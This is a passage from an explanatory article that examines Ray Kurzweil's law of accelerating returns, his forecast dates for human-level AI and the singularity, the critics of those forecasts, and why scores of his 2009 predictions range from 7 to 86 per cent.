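# Early-2010s predictions of accelerating technological progress and how they have fared

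## What was predicted in the early 2010s, and who predicted it?

Around 2010, several inventors, computer scientists and writers argued that technological progress was accelerating, and regularly enough for them to predict when future developments would occur. The best known was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had led the development of the first software that could read print in almost any typeface. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges conversing by text with a person and a machine would fail to tell which was which. He expected the singularity, when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond what anyone can now foresee, around 2045. He based these dates on what he called, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), the law of accelerating returns, the claim that measures of information technology grow exponentially or faster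 because each generation of tools helps to build the next.

Other people, including several economists, looked at the same decades and saw no general acceleration, or saw it only in computing. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so we can check a good part of this against events, but we first need to define a few terms.

### Exponentials, double exponentials and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so that its doubling time stays the same. Growth is double exponential when the rate of growth itself rises exponentially, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose two quantities both start at 1. The steady one doubles every two years for good. The quickening one also doubles every two years in the first decade, then every year in the second decade and every six months in the third. (Real double exponential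 growth would shorten the doubling time smoothly. The steps only keep the sums easy.)

| Years elapsed | Steady: doubles every two years | Quickening: doubling time halves each decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 30 | 32,768 | about 34 billion |

The two kinds of growth are indistinguishable after ten years, but after thirty the accelerating one is about a million times ahead. A forecaster who mistakes one for the other can therefore seem accurate for a decade and later be very wrong.

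Progress in computing is usually measured by price-performance, the computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, put its doubling time at three years at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year by the time he was writing. That is double exponential growth, which he attributed to people putting more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. The AI researcher Shane Legg, a sympathetic reader, was more cautious. He plotted fifty years of the fastest supercomputers, and in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) he reported that he had long doubted the double exponential, now saw some evidence for it, and thought it unlikely to last much longer.

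A single technology tends to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, grows fast and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, which is a problem for anyone extending a trend. Kurzweil replied that the long trend in computing is a series of S-curves, in which each technology takes over from the last. By his account, engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and still hold the vacuum. By around 1960 transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios, and they continued the trend. Kurzweil counted Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, as describing the fifth technology to improve computing's price-performance, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. He may be right, but five technologies provide only four transitions to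 generalise from.

The measures also differ. Moore's law counts components on a chip, price-performance measures how much computing a given amount of money buys, and Legg's graph tracked the speed of the world's fastest machines in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), whatever they cost. A government that doubles its budget for a supercomputer raises Legg's line without changing price-performance.

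### The forecasters and the sceptics

Kurzweil wrote in October 2010 because reviewers had begun to assess the predictions for 2009 that he had made in a 1990s book. He reviewed 147 of them and judged 86 per cent to be correct or "essentially correct", but other assessors disagree with that figure. He also explained how he came to forecasting. Some thirty years earlier, he had concluded that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he started collecting data on technology to fit his own projects to the world that would exist when he finished them.

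The idea reached a mass audience a few months later. TIME's cover story for February 21, 2011, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", was a profile of Kurzweil and his movement by Lev Grossman. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, welcomed it as generally favourable coverage. A documentary about Kurzweil, *Transcendent Man*, opened the same month, and he promoted it on talk shows. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* presented the profile as five "incredible predictions" and warned that the human species might be obsolete by 2045. Neither immortality nor obsolescence is a fair test of Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, which was that machine intelligence would bring about a transformation. Immortality is a further claim about medicine, and obsolescence is close to the opposite of what he hoped for, since he expected people to merge with their machines.

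Kurzweil did not coin this sense of "singularity", which Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had popularized in 1993. Vinge said then that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, a talk to an AI conference in July 2010, Vinge (2010) kept the same range and called the singularity the most likely outcome barring a catastrophe. His range ends fifteen years before Kurzweil's date of 2045, partly because the two men defined the singularity differently. Vinge meant the creation of beings that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect, while Kurzweil expected machines to match people many years before the upheaval he called the singularity.

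Legg worked at University College London and would soon co-found the AI company DeepMind. Each year he published a review of his forecast that human-level AI would arrive in the 2020s. He focused on what such AI would require, and examined computing power and brain science to see what was still missing.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology focused on the labour market. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), they argued that digital technology was advancing faster than many workers and firms could adapt. They shared Kurzweil's view of how fast computing was advancing but gave little weight to his predicted dates.

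Sceptics doubted different parts of the predictions. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, writing with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, disputed the AI forecast. According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software would have to come from a detailed science of the brain, from copying brains or from building an equivalent from scratch, and he thought none of these likely by 2045. He also proposed a "complexity break", in which each advance in understanding the mind reveals a more complicated layer underneath. AI Impacts found the case hard to assess because Allen gave no measure of how far research had to go or how fast it was moving. That criticism seems fair, since his argument cannot rule out a particular year without those measures.

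The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had used up its easy gains and that the incomes of typical families had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Robert Gordon, also an economist, argued in the 2012 paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* that computers had done less for productivity than electricity, the combustion engine and running water had. Both were writing about the economy, and their arguments were compatible with Kurzweil's claims about chips.

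### Old forecasts, defended anew

Most of the forecasts the public heard in 2010 and 2011 had been made earlier, and how much credit each one deserves depends partly on when it was made.

Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in the mid-1980s and published it in 1990. In it, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 and that a worldwide communications network would connect people in the 1990s. Both predictions had come true long before 2010, when he cited them as evidence for his method.

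*The Age of Spiritual Machines* followed in 1999, with the 147 predictions for 2009 and further sets for 2019, 2029 and 2099. It already included the most famous forecast of the early 2010s, that machines would routinely pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on this forecast in 2002, and in 2010 he described it as one of his consistent predictions. The book also includes the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001) devoted an essay to it, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which he began by complaining that people misunderstand the future because they expect it to resemble the present.

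The year 2045 comes from *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil wrote in 2004 and published in September 2005. In it, he also forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain by around 2020. He published two more books on the subject, *How to Create a Mind* in 2012 and *The Singularity Is Nearer* in June 2024.

In December 2009 Legg made a new forecast that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020. Kurzweil's essay also contained some new short-range forecasts, though he did not label them as such. He marked 12 of his predictions for 2009 as "essentially correct" because they would probably come true within a year or two, which made them new predictions for 2011 or 2012.

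The other predicted dates did not change. Kurzweil kept 2029 and Vinge kept 2005 to 2030. Legg had said 2025 for about ten years, and after working out his probabilities more carefully, he still thought it the most likely single year. This could reflect steady judgment, or it could equally mean that nothing that happened in the decade was capable of changing their predictions.

### Trends, dates and progress as a whole

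Arguments about these forecasts often go wrong because people use evidence for one sort of claim to defend another. Forecasters made at least three sorts of claim.

Some forecasts only extend a measured trend. Legg's forecast of 10^18 FLOPS is a clear example, since anyone can check it against a list of the fastest machines. It does not settle what those machines will be able to do, as Legg acknowledged. He wrote that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Computing power could therefore grow as he predicted without human-level AI appearing, which is roughly what Allen expected.

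A forecast of exponential growth can miss by a large factor and still be only a few years off. In the 1990s Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer of 20 petaflops (2 × 10^16 FLOPS) by 2009. Late in 2010 the fastest machine in the world, China's Tianhe-1A, ran at roughly an eighth of that speed, and IBM's 20-petaflop Sequoia was due to begin work in 2012. One critic called the prediction laughably wrong, and Kurzweil called it a few years off. Both were describing the same eightfold gap, which amounts to three years if speed doubles every year.

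Other forecasts give a date by which a product or capability will exist. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use translating telephones, which turn speech in one language into speech in another. His graphs showed the price-performance of computing on course through 2008, but he conceded that nobody could buy such a telephone as of June 2009. Translation apps then came out, including the Spanish–English translator Jibbigo for the iPhone that October, and he counted the prediction as met, while allowing that one could argue about the word "common". The computing trend could not show whether the prediction would be met. A capability also depends on software, on somebody deciding to build it and on customers wanting it, which a graph of computations per dollar does not measure.

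The largest claim is that progress as a whole is speeding up. Kurzweil held that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years' worth of progress at the pace of its opening years, against about 20 for the entire twentieth. Ten years at twice the opening pace, ten at four times, and so on through ten decades add up to 20,460. But Kurzweil measured progress by counting "paradigm shifts" such as the printing press and the mobile phone, so the result depends heavily on which inventions someone chooses to include.

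Economists would rather look at output per person. A 2005 post on the economics site Econlib proposed a test based on this measure. If output per person in 2025 were more than five times its 2005 level, growth would have made worries about American debt and pensions trivial. Fivefold growth in twenty years means about 8.4 per cent a year, roughly four times the long-run American pace. Cowen's 2011 complaint shows how this claim can fail while the others hold. Phones and websites were improving quickly, much as Kurzweil had predicted, while the typical American family's income was hardly growing.

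## How does the law of accelerating returns turn a trend into a date?

The law of accelerating returns was Kurzweil's reason for expecting the past trend in computing speeds to continue. To get a date from that trend, he also needed an estimate of how much computing a mind requires.

In his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short "laws" by scientists and other writers, Kurzweil used computer design to show how one generation of tools helps build the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next design. Improvements also multiply, so if a better circuit and a better processor layout each double a computer's speed, together they quadruple it.

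The argument also depends on new technologies taking over as old ones level off. In 2010 Kurzweil argued that a stalled technology creates "research pressure" to find its replacement.

Pressure gives researchers a motive to look for a replacement, but it does not guarantee that they will find one in time. Suppose each new technology allows a thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, and a new one arrives every twenty years. Computing power then doubles every two years on average. If one replacement comes ten years late, the same ten doublings take thirty years, and the average doubling time rises to three years. Steady exponential growth therefore requires replacements on a regular schedule, and double exponential growth requires them to come ever faster or bring ever larger gains.

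Critics often compare technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replied in 2001 that technology depends on resources that do not run out in the same way, namely the tools each generation leaves to the next, and the ingenuity and changing markets that keep supplying new options. This is a fair answer to the claim that growth must soon stop for lack of materials, but it does not explain why the next technology should arrive on schedule.

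### The equations

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, t is time, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

V = C₁ × W

W = C₂ × (the sum of V over all the time from 0 to t)

Better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and better computers add proportionally more knowledge each year. Putting the two together, the yearly gain in knowledge is

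dW/dt = C₁C₂ × W

Knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to its current amount, like money at compound interest, so W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t), where W₀ is the initial amount of knowledge. (The essay leaves out W₀, which would make knowledge zero at the start and at every later time.) Computing power (V) is a fixed multiple of W, so it grows exponentially too.

But his data showed the doubling time shrinking, so he added N, the amount people spend on computation, and assumed that N grows exponentially by itself. If N = e^(gt), where g is the growth rate of spending, then

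dW/dt = C₁C₂ × e^(gt) × W

The growth rate of knowledge is now C₁C₂e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is W = W₀ × exp[(C₁C₂/g)(e^(gt) − 1)], a double exponential. The essay's final formula instead simplifies to a constant raised to the power of t², so the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year rather than by a fixed percentage. Kurzweil called this a double exponential, but it grows more slowly than one, so his error understates the growth that his assumptions imply.

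The model's exponential growth depends on the assumption that the yearly gain in knowledge stays proportional to computing power, however much people already know. Replacing W with W^a on the right-hand side of the simple model shows how much this assumption matters. When a is 1, growth is exponential. When a is ½, W grows roughly as the square of time, so after ten years the next doubling takes about four years, and after a hundred years it takes about 41. When a is 2, W becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil's first equation may well be conservative, as he said, because innovations multiply one another, but this does not show that each innovation is as easy to find as the last.

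The economist Barkley Rosser raised this problem in a 2005 comment on Econlib. He noted that if research brings diminishing returns, innovations could come twice as fast without productivity improving twice as fast. He was writing about the economy, but the same thing could happen inside the computer industry, and the past record would not necessarily reveal it. If a is ½ and spending grows exponentially, the model produces an ordinary exponential in which knowledge doubles twice for every doubling of spending. Decades of smooth growth could therefore come from firms spending more and more to overcome increasing difficulty, and that growth would slow as soon as the spending did. A graph of price-performance could look the same under this explanation as under Kurzweil's, because it leaves out research spending.

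The model also never produces a singularity in the mathematical sense. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and takes the function here to be the rate of progress. Exponential and double exponential curves never reach infinity. Kurzweil agreed that the growth rates stay finite and said the change would only look like a sudden break to people as they are now.

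Kurzweil usually says that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If so, and if the twentieth century amounts to twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, repeating that progress again and again takes about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The times keep shrinking, but by less each time. The historian Michael Bess misses this in *Appendix L*, an online supplement on Kurzweil. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the world would repeat the progress of the whole twentieth century in fourteen years and then again in seven. Bess keeps halving the time and finds that after about 27 years a century's progress takes eight hours, which he rightly calls absurd. Kurzweil invited the misreading, since he also wrote that the acceleration was itself accelerating.

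### From a brain to 2029

To forecast when computers would match the human brain, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the whole brain from the parts that researchers had managed to imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 instructions per second to match the image processing in the retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons that do this processing, so scaling up by weight gives roughly 10^14 for the whole brain. A model of how people locate sounds also scaled up to about 10^14, and a simulation of a piece of the cerebellum to 10^15. Kurzweil used 10^16 to be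 on the safe side. He thought that copying a particular person's mind, with the detailed behaviour of each neuron, might take 10^19.

These estimates agree fairly well, but each takes a region that researchers understand and scales it up by weight or number of neurons, which assumes that the rest of the brain needs no more computing per gram. Kurzweil answered that the exact figure hardly matters, because even an error of several orders of magnitude shifts the date by only a few years. In the 2005 book he put the delay from a thousandfold error at about eight years. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so he was assuming a doubling roughly every ten months. His answer therefore depends on computing improving as fast as he expected. At one doubling every two years, the same error would delay the date by twenty years.

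His chart showed $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. He moved this date up to around 2020, arguing that specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet would provide more computation per dollar. Then he allowed about another decade for the software, which put the forecast at the end of the 2020s.

That decade does not come from the chart. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's reasoning: the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year, and working models followed closely behind the data, so understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never measures this progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. A further question is whether AI needed an understanding of the brain at all. Kurzweil had already chosen the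 date by 1999, before he published this calculation.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He was commenting on *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson guessed that it would take many centuries or even millennia. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when researchers will have the necessary ideas. But he also thought Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Powered flight, he wrote, still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. His argument undermines both Kurzweil's date and Aaronson's without supporting a different one.

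### From all brains to 2045

The later date uses the same curve with a much larger target. Kurzweil allowed for ten billion people at 10^16 calculations per second each, so the human race comes to 10^26. He expected the world to spend about $10^12 a year on computation by 2030. AI Impacts sets out the rest of the calculation step by step:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10^17 | 10^26 |
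| Calculations per second that a year's spending of $10^12 buys | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he projected that machine intelligence would exceed that of the human race a billionfold by then. He judged that matching it would not be a profound enough change.

AI Impacts could find no reason for the factor of a billion. It might serve as an upper limit, a date by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but the calculation does not explain why the early 2030s would be too early. Kurzweil's figure has also varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. The publisher's description of his 2024 book says a millionfold, also by 2045. At one doubling every eight months, a target a thousand times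 lower should arrive more than six years sooner, unless computing has fallen behind schedule by about as much.

AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compares the computing capacity built in one year with the total capacity of human brains, when he should count all the machines in use. This error matters less because computers last only a few years, so the capacity built in a year would be fairly close to the total in use.

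The rate of growth that the calculation requires is more of a problem. The 2001 essay predicts that $1,000 will buy about 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. To reach 10^26 by 2045, price-performance would have to grow ten-billionfold in 22 years, which means 33 doublings, or one every eight months. If it doubled once a year from 2023, as Kurzweil believed it was already doing around 2000, it would reach 10^26 in 2056. If it doubled every two years, it would get there in 2089. Unless computing improves faster than the fastest pace he had observed, the forecast is therefore at least eleven years too early.

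On the 2005 book's figures, going from 10^17 in, say, 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 takes thirty doublings in thirteen years, or one every five months. Kurzweil added that specialised chips and idle computers would probably raise the figure for the early 2030s to 10^20. Starting from there, the doubling time is about eight months. The 2045 date therefore depends on his optimistic figure, even though he presented the lower one as his main estimate.

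### Fitting the curve

The faster pace comes from a curve that Kurzweil fitted to 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The formula in his essay can be written as

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^E, where E = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This formula is a true double exponential, unlike the one the essay derives from theory. It gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in the late 2040s.

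Other curves fit the same century about equally well. Take the formula's own values for 1900, 1950 and 2000 and run a quadratic through them, so that E contains a term in the square of time. This is close to the kind of growth that Kurzweil's algebra actually produced. Over the whole century the two curves never differ by more than a factor of about one and a half, while the quantity they describe grows by more than fourteen orders of magnitude. No collection of 49 assorted machines could separate them reliably. But they give different dates, as does a plain exponential through the values for 1900 and 2000:

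| Curve | $1,000 buys 10^16 | $1,000 buys 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 2023 | 2049 |
| Quadratic | 2026 | 2059 |
| Plain exponential | 2046 | 2115 |

The plain exponential fits poorly, giving a value more than a hundred times too high for 1950, so Kurzweil was right that growth had sped up during the century. But the data could not show that it would keep speeding up in the way he chose. That choice hardly affects the date for a single brain, but it moves the date for all brains by ten years. Even his own curve does not reach 10^26 until nearly four years after 2045.

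Critics also object that the fit combines silicon chips with earlier machines, which improved more slowly. A single curve through both must bend upwards, and it keeps bending when extended, although the bend may only mark a one-off change from one technology to another. A more ordinary explanation for the fast growth around 2000 is that chip companies were racing to beat the industry's published targets. Many engineers already expected the gains in speed from smaller transistors to run out. Kurzweil worked from the shape of the curve and gave these details little weight.

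The selection of machines may matter too. Computers tend to become famous because they were unusually good for their time, so a list of famous ones follows the leading edge. Kurzweil could reply that Moravec found the same upward bend in a similar chart of a different, though overlapping, set of machines. For the years from 2000 onwards, the essay also switches to counting the kind of calculations used in neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells. Kurzweil judged these calculations at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones and estimated that the switch made a difference of about six years.

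Kurzweil had a better answer to Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, who described Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. On that view, the trend continued because companies had agreed to aim for it. Kurzweil pointed out that price-performance had been improving since the mechanical tabulators of the 1890 census, long before Moore's law existed. The target therefore cannot have created the whole trend, though it may have helped keep it so regular in later decades.

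### Does the larger curve level off?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis questioned whether a chain of S-curves adds up to endless exponential growth. Kurzweil had used Modis's list of major milestones in the history of life and technology as evidence of acceleration. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis argued that natural growth processes follow the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, and that the succession of technologies should follow a larger S-curve, so the rate of change would peak and then decline.

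It is hard to tell from past data whether growth is exponential or logistic. When a logistic process has reached a tenth of its final level, it is only 10 per cent below the exponential curve it followed at the start. That gap is too small to see on a graph that covers fourteen orders of magnitude.

Kurzweil accepted that computing had a ceiling but argued that it was very high. In the 2005 book he estimated that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform 10^42 calculations per second without giving off much heat, which is 10^16 times what he expected $1,000 to buy in 2045. In 2001 he did not expect computing to approach its limits this century, but by 2010 he expected it to reach them late in the century. Either way, his forecast for 2045 is well within the physical limits. His calculation leaves out the cost of factories, the difficulty of design and a possible lack of customers, any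 of which could impose a much lower ceiling. Modis faced a different problem, because it is very hard to tell from the early part of a logistic curve where it will level off.

Aaronson doubted Kurzweil's selection of trends. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that Kurzweil saw exponentials everywhere, from transistor density to the number of internet hosts: "you name it, he'll plot it on a log scale". Aaronson saw progress in transport and energy slowing down. He acknowledged that Kurzweil knew every exponential ends eventually, but they disagreed about whether current trends would continue until they met physical limits. Other readers accused Kurzweil more bluntly of choosing examples that suited him. Even a large collection of rising curves is weak evidence of a general pattern unless the trends that did not rise are counted too.

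### Which technologies count?

Kurzweil replied to such counterexamples that the law covers only information technologies. In 2010 he explained that computing, storing or transmitting a bit takes tiny resources, so engineers can keep moving to new methods when the old ones reach their limits. Cars and aircraft have to move people, whose size is fixed, and this gives him a physical reason to expect faster progress in computing than in transport.

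Kurzweil had narrowed the law's scope by 2010. In 2001 he wrote that it "applies to all of technology", but in 2010 he wrote that it "does not apply to non-information technologies". When people asked why razors did not gain blades exponentially, he answered that shavers were "not (yet)" an information technology. In the 2010 essay, he still extended the law to any process in which patterns of information evolve, including biological evolution.

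That "yet" makes the law harder to refute. Kurzweil held that the law applies to a technology once it becomes an information technology, and that medicine had just become one. Rapid progress in medicine would then support the law, but if progress is slow, a defender can reply that the change is not complete. The claim becomes testable only when someone names the technology and the measure in advance, as Kurzweil did for the price-performance of computing and for DNA sequencing, where he said the cost per base pair had halved every year since 1990.

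The measure is less clear for solar power. Kurzweil told an interviewer in 2011 that solar energy had been doubling every two years for twenty years and was eight doublings away from meeting the world's needs. But a solar panel has to catch sunlight over an area, so engineers cannot keep shrinking it as they shrink a transistor. He was also counting how much solar power people had installed, while the law is about how much a given sum buys. Installation can grow exponentially for a long time because the market started from almost nothing or because governments subsidise it.

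Restricting the law to information technologies also weakens Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress. He based that claim on a count of inventions of every kind, most of which had nothing to do with processing information. The restricted law can support it only if most other technologies first become information technologies, and he had no curve for how fast that would happen.

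## Why do scores of Kurzweil's predictions range from 7 to 86 per cent?

The predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* gave people their first chance to check Kurzweil's method against a long list of specific claims. Kurzweil scored himself at 86 per cent in October 2010. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013) asked two groups of volunteers to judge the same book, and they accepted 42 and 30 per cent of its predictions. In 2022 a former Google engineer scored a different list at 7 per cent.

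| Assessor | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108, for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's second group, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Former Google engineer, 2022 | 59, mostly for 2019 | 7% | 93% |

"Right" here includes predictions that Kurzweil called "essentially correct" and those that the volunteers called "weakly true". Where a row adds up to less than 100 per cent, the assessors called the remaining predictions partly correct or could not decide.

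### How each assessor went about it

The argument started in January 2010, when Michael Anissimov, who blogged at Accelerating Future and seems to have admired Kurzweil, listed seven predictions for 2009 that looked wrong to him. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick out seven when the book contained 108. By his count, 89 were entirely correct, 13 more would come true within a few years, three were partially correct, two were about ten years off, and one, meant as a joke, was wrong. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, described the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

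Kurzweil had a point about Anissimov's selection of predictions. Even if all seven were wrong, the other 94 per cent could still have been correct. Measuring the success rate requires checking the whole list or a random sample of it.

By October the list had grown to 147 predictions. Kurzweil now called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The book and the target year had not changed, but the longer list had 14 more "partially correct" predictions, and his score fell by eight points. Some of the 17 were plain misses. One was that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. Kurzweil conceded that they did not, but gave it partial credit because dictation software had become available on the iPhone. Another was that the greatest gains would continue to be in the stock market. The Dow Jones index began 1999 a little under 10,000 and ended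 2009 a little over it, but he gave this partial credit because bonds and property had done worse.

Armstrong began with ten predictions chosen at random and judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent, so he recruited nine volunteers to rate statements from the book on a scale from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false). A second group came from Youtopia, a website where people earned points for voluntary work. The nine volunteers were fairly decisive, giving a flat "true" or "false" in 59 per cent of their ratings. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

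The engineer took his list from Wikipedia, as it stood when Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, cited it in support of the 86 per cent figure, although that figure came from a different list, Kurzweil's own. The Wikipedia list draws on several books and condenses their wording. About three in five of its entries concern 2019, and volunteers in 2020 judged the book's predictions for that year more harshly than Armstrong's volunteers had judged those for 2009. The 7 and 86 per cent scores therefore cover largely different predictions, and the gap between them is not a disagreement about one record.

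He also graded strictly. Every part of a prediction had to be correct, and a prototype did not count as evidence that people were using a technology. He left out claims about raw computing speed because he thought the measure meaningless, which removed some of Kurzweil's better results. Four of the remaining 59 predictions passed, or 7 per cent. Counting three borderline cases as correct raises the score to 7 out of 62, or 11 per cent.

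He was not quite consistent in how strictly he scored. He accepted the prediction that people could give their computers spoken commands in 2009 because it was literally true, although the technology worked badly. He rejected the prediction that people would use displays built into eyeglasses, which was also literally true, because pilots already had something similar in 1999. Either rule is defensible, but a scorer should apply the same one throughout.

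### What did the predictions mean?

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" such as rings and earrings, and marked this correct. He counted phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to blouses, computers in hearing aids and health monitors woven into underwear. He argued that any computerised device serving one person's needs is a personal computer, even if it is sold under another name, and cited a market estimate that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009.

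Most readers would take Kurzweil's prediction to mean that the computer is part of the garment or the ring, which a phone in a pocket is not. Counting the phone also makes the prediction close to true when he wrote it, since pocket organisers had been on sale since the mid-1990s. Rennie made this objection in IEEE Spectrum to Kurzweil's similar claim from 2005, that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If Kurzweil only meant that phones and other small devices would take over their work, much of his audience may already have had those devices.

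Kurzweil has a better case on keyboards. He had predicted that most portable computers would not have them, and a critic who was thinking of laptops called this false. Kurzweil answered that the original passage described devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions. That describes a touchscreen phone well, which is striking for a prediction from the 1990s. But to justify the word "most", he counted cameras, game players and MP3 players, few of which did any of those things. He had also predicted that people would primarily use portable computers, and his main evidence for this was that laptops had started to outsell desktops. He therefore counted nearly every pocket device as a portable computer to defend the first prediction, but used the term to mean laptops when defending the second.

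The prediction about three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, is harder to defend. Kurzweil had said that they would be "commonly used" by 2009. He told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors were already of this kind. By October he claimed this only for camera chips and microscopic mechanical sensors, yet he still marked the prediction correct. Rennie called the chips a niche product and cited a forecast from the market researchers Yole Développement that by 2015 they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest. Kurzweil's essay includes a similar forecast, that chips joined by vertical connections through the silicon would make up 6 per cent of the whole market by 2015. That figure leaves out chips stacked by other methods, but it seems inconsistent with the claim that three-dimensional chips were common in 2009.

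Kurzweil, Rennie and the engineer could agree on every fact about the translation app Jibbigo and still give different marks to Kurzweil's prediction of a translating telephone, because they applied different tests. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly use the technology, and for "many language pairs". He rated this "essentially correct", citing the apps of late 2009. Jibbigo, his leading example, launched with a single pair and added three more in 2010. In the chapter on disabilities he had also predicted that hearing people would commonly use listening machines that translate speech. He explained that this meant a translating telephone, cited Jibbigo again, and rated it "correct". His test was whether the product existed, while Rennie's was whether many people used it. The engineer, grading an earlier version of the forecast, asked whether the translations were any good, and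 thought them close to useless in 2010.

Much of the disagreement comes from words about frequency. One reader of Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil calls something "common" if it is on sale, however few people own it, and "typical" if it would not surprise us. Kurzweil had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get near a dozen, he counted the printer and other equipment on a person's desk, and he expected multi-core chips to take the total past twelve. He also predicted that computers would "routinely" include cameras and reliably recognise their owners' faces. He marked that prediction correct, while noting that face recognition was not yet in wide use.

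The word "transactions" caused a similar problem. Kurzweil predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online, which a shopper would take to mean purchases. He marked the prediction correct because traders exchanged some $3.2 trillion a day in the currency markets and trading programs split each order into many small ones. If every automated trade counts as one transaction, just as a grocery purchase does, he is probably right.

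### How late is wrong?

Kurzweil classed predictions that came true a year or two late as "essentially correct". He defended this category with a scene from his film *The Singularity Is Near*, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He said he would lose his bet with Mitch Kapor in that case, but his picture of the future would have been right and Kapor's wrong, because Kapor expected it to take centuries for a computer to pass the test, if one ever did.

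Overlooking an error of a few years is reasonable in a dispute about whether machines can ever do something, but for other purposes those years matter a great deal. Kurzweil took up forecasting because inventions fail when their timing is wrong, and Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that anyone who had built a business in the 2000s on widespread speech translation or self-driving cars could have been in trouble. An error of two years is also about a fifth of the period for a prediction made about ten years ahead.

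But the allowance for lateness explains little of the disagreement. Without it, Kurzweil's own score falls from 86 to 78 per cent, which is still almost twice what the more generous group of volunteers gave him. The rest of that gap must come from how people read and divided up the predictions.

### How many predictions are in a sentence?

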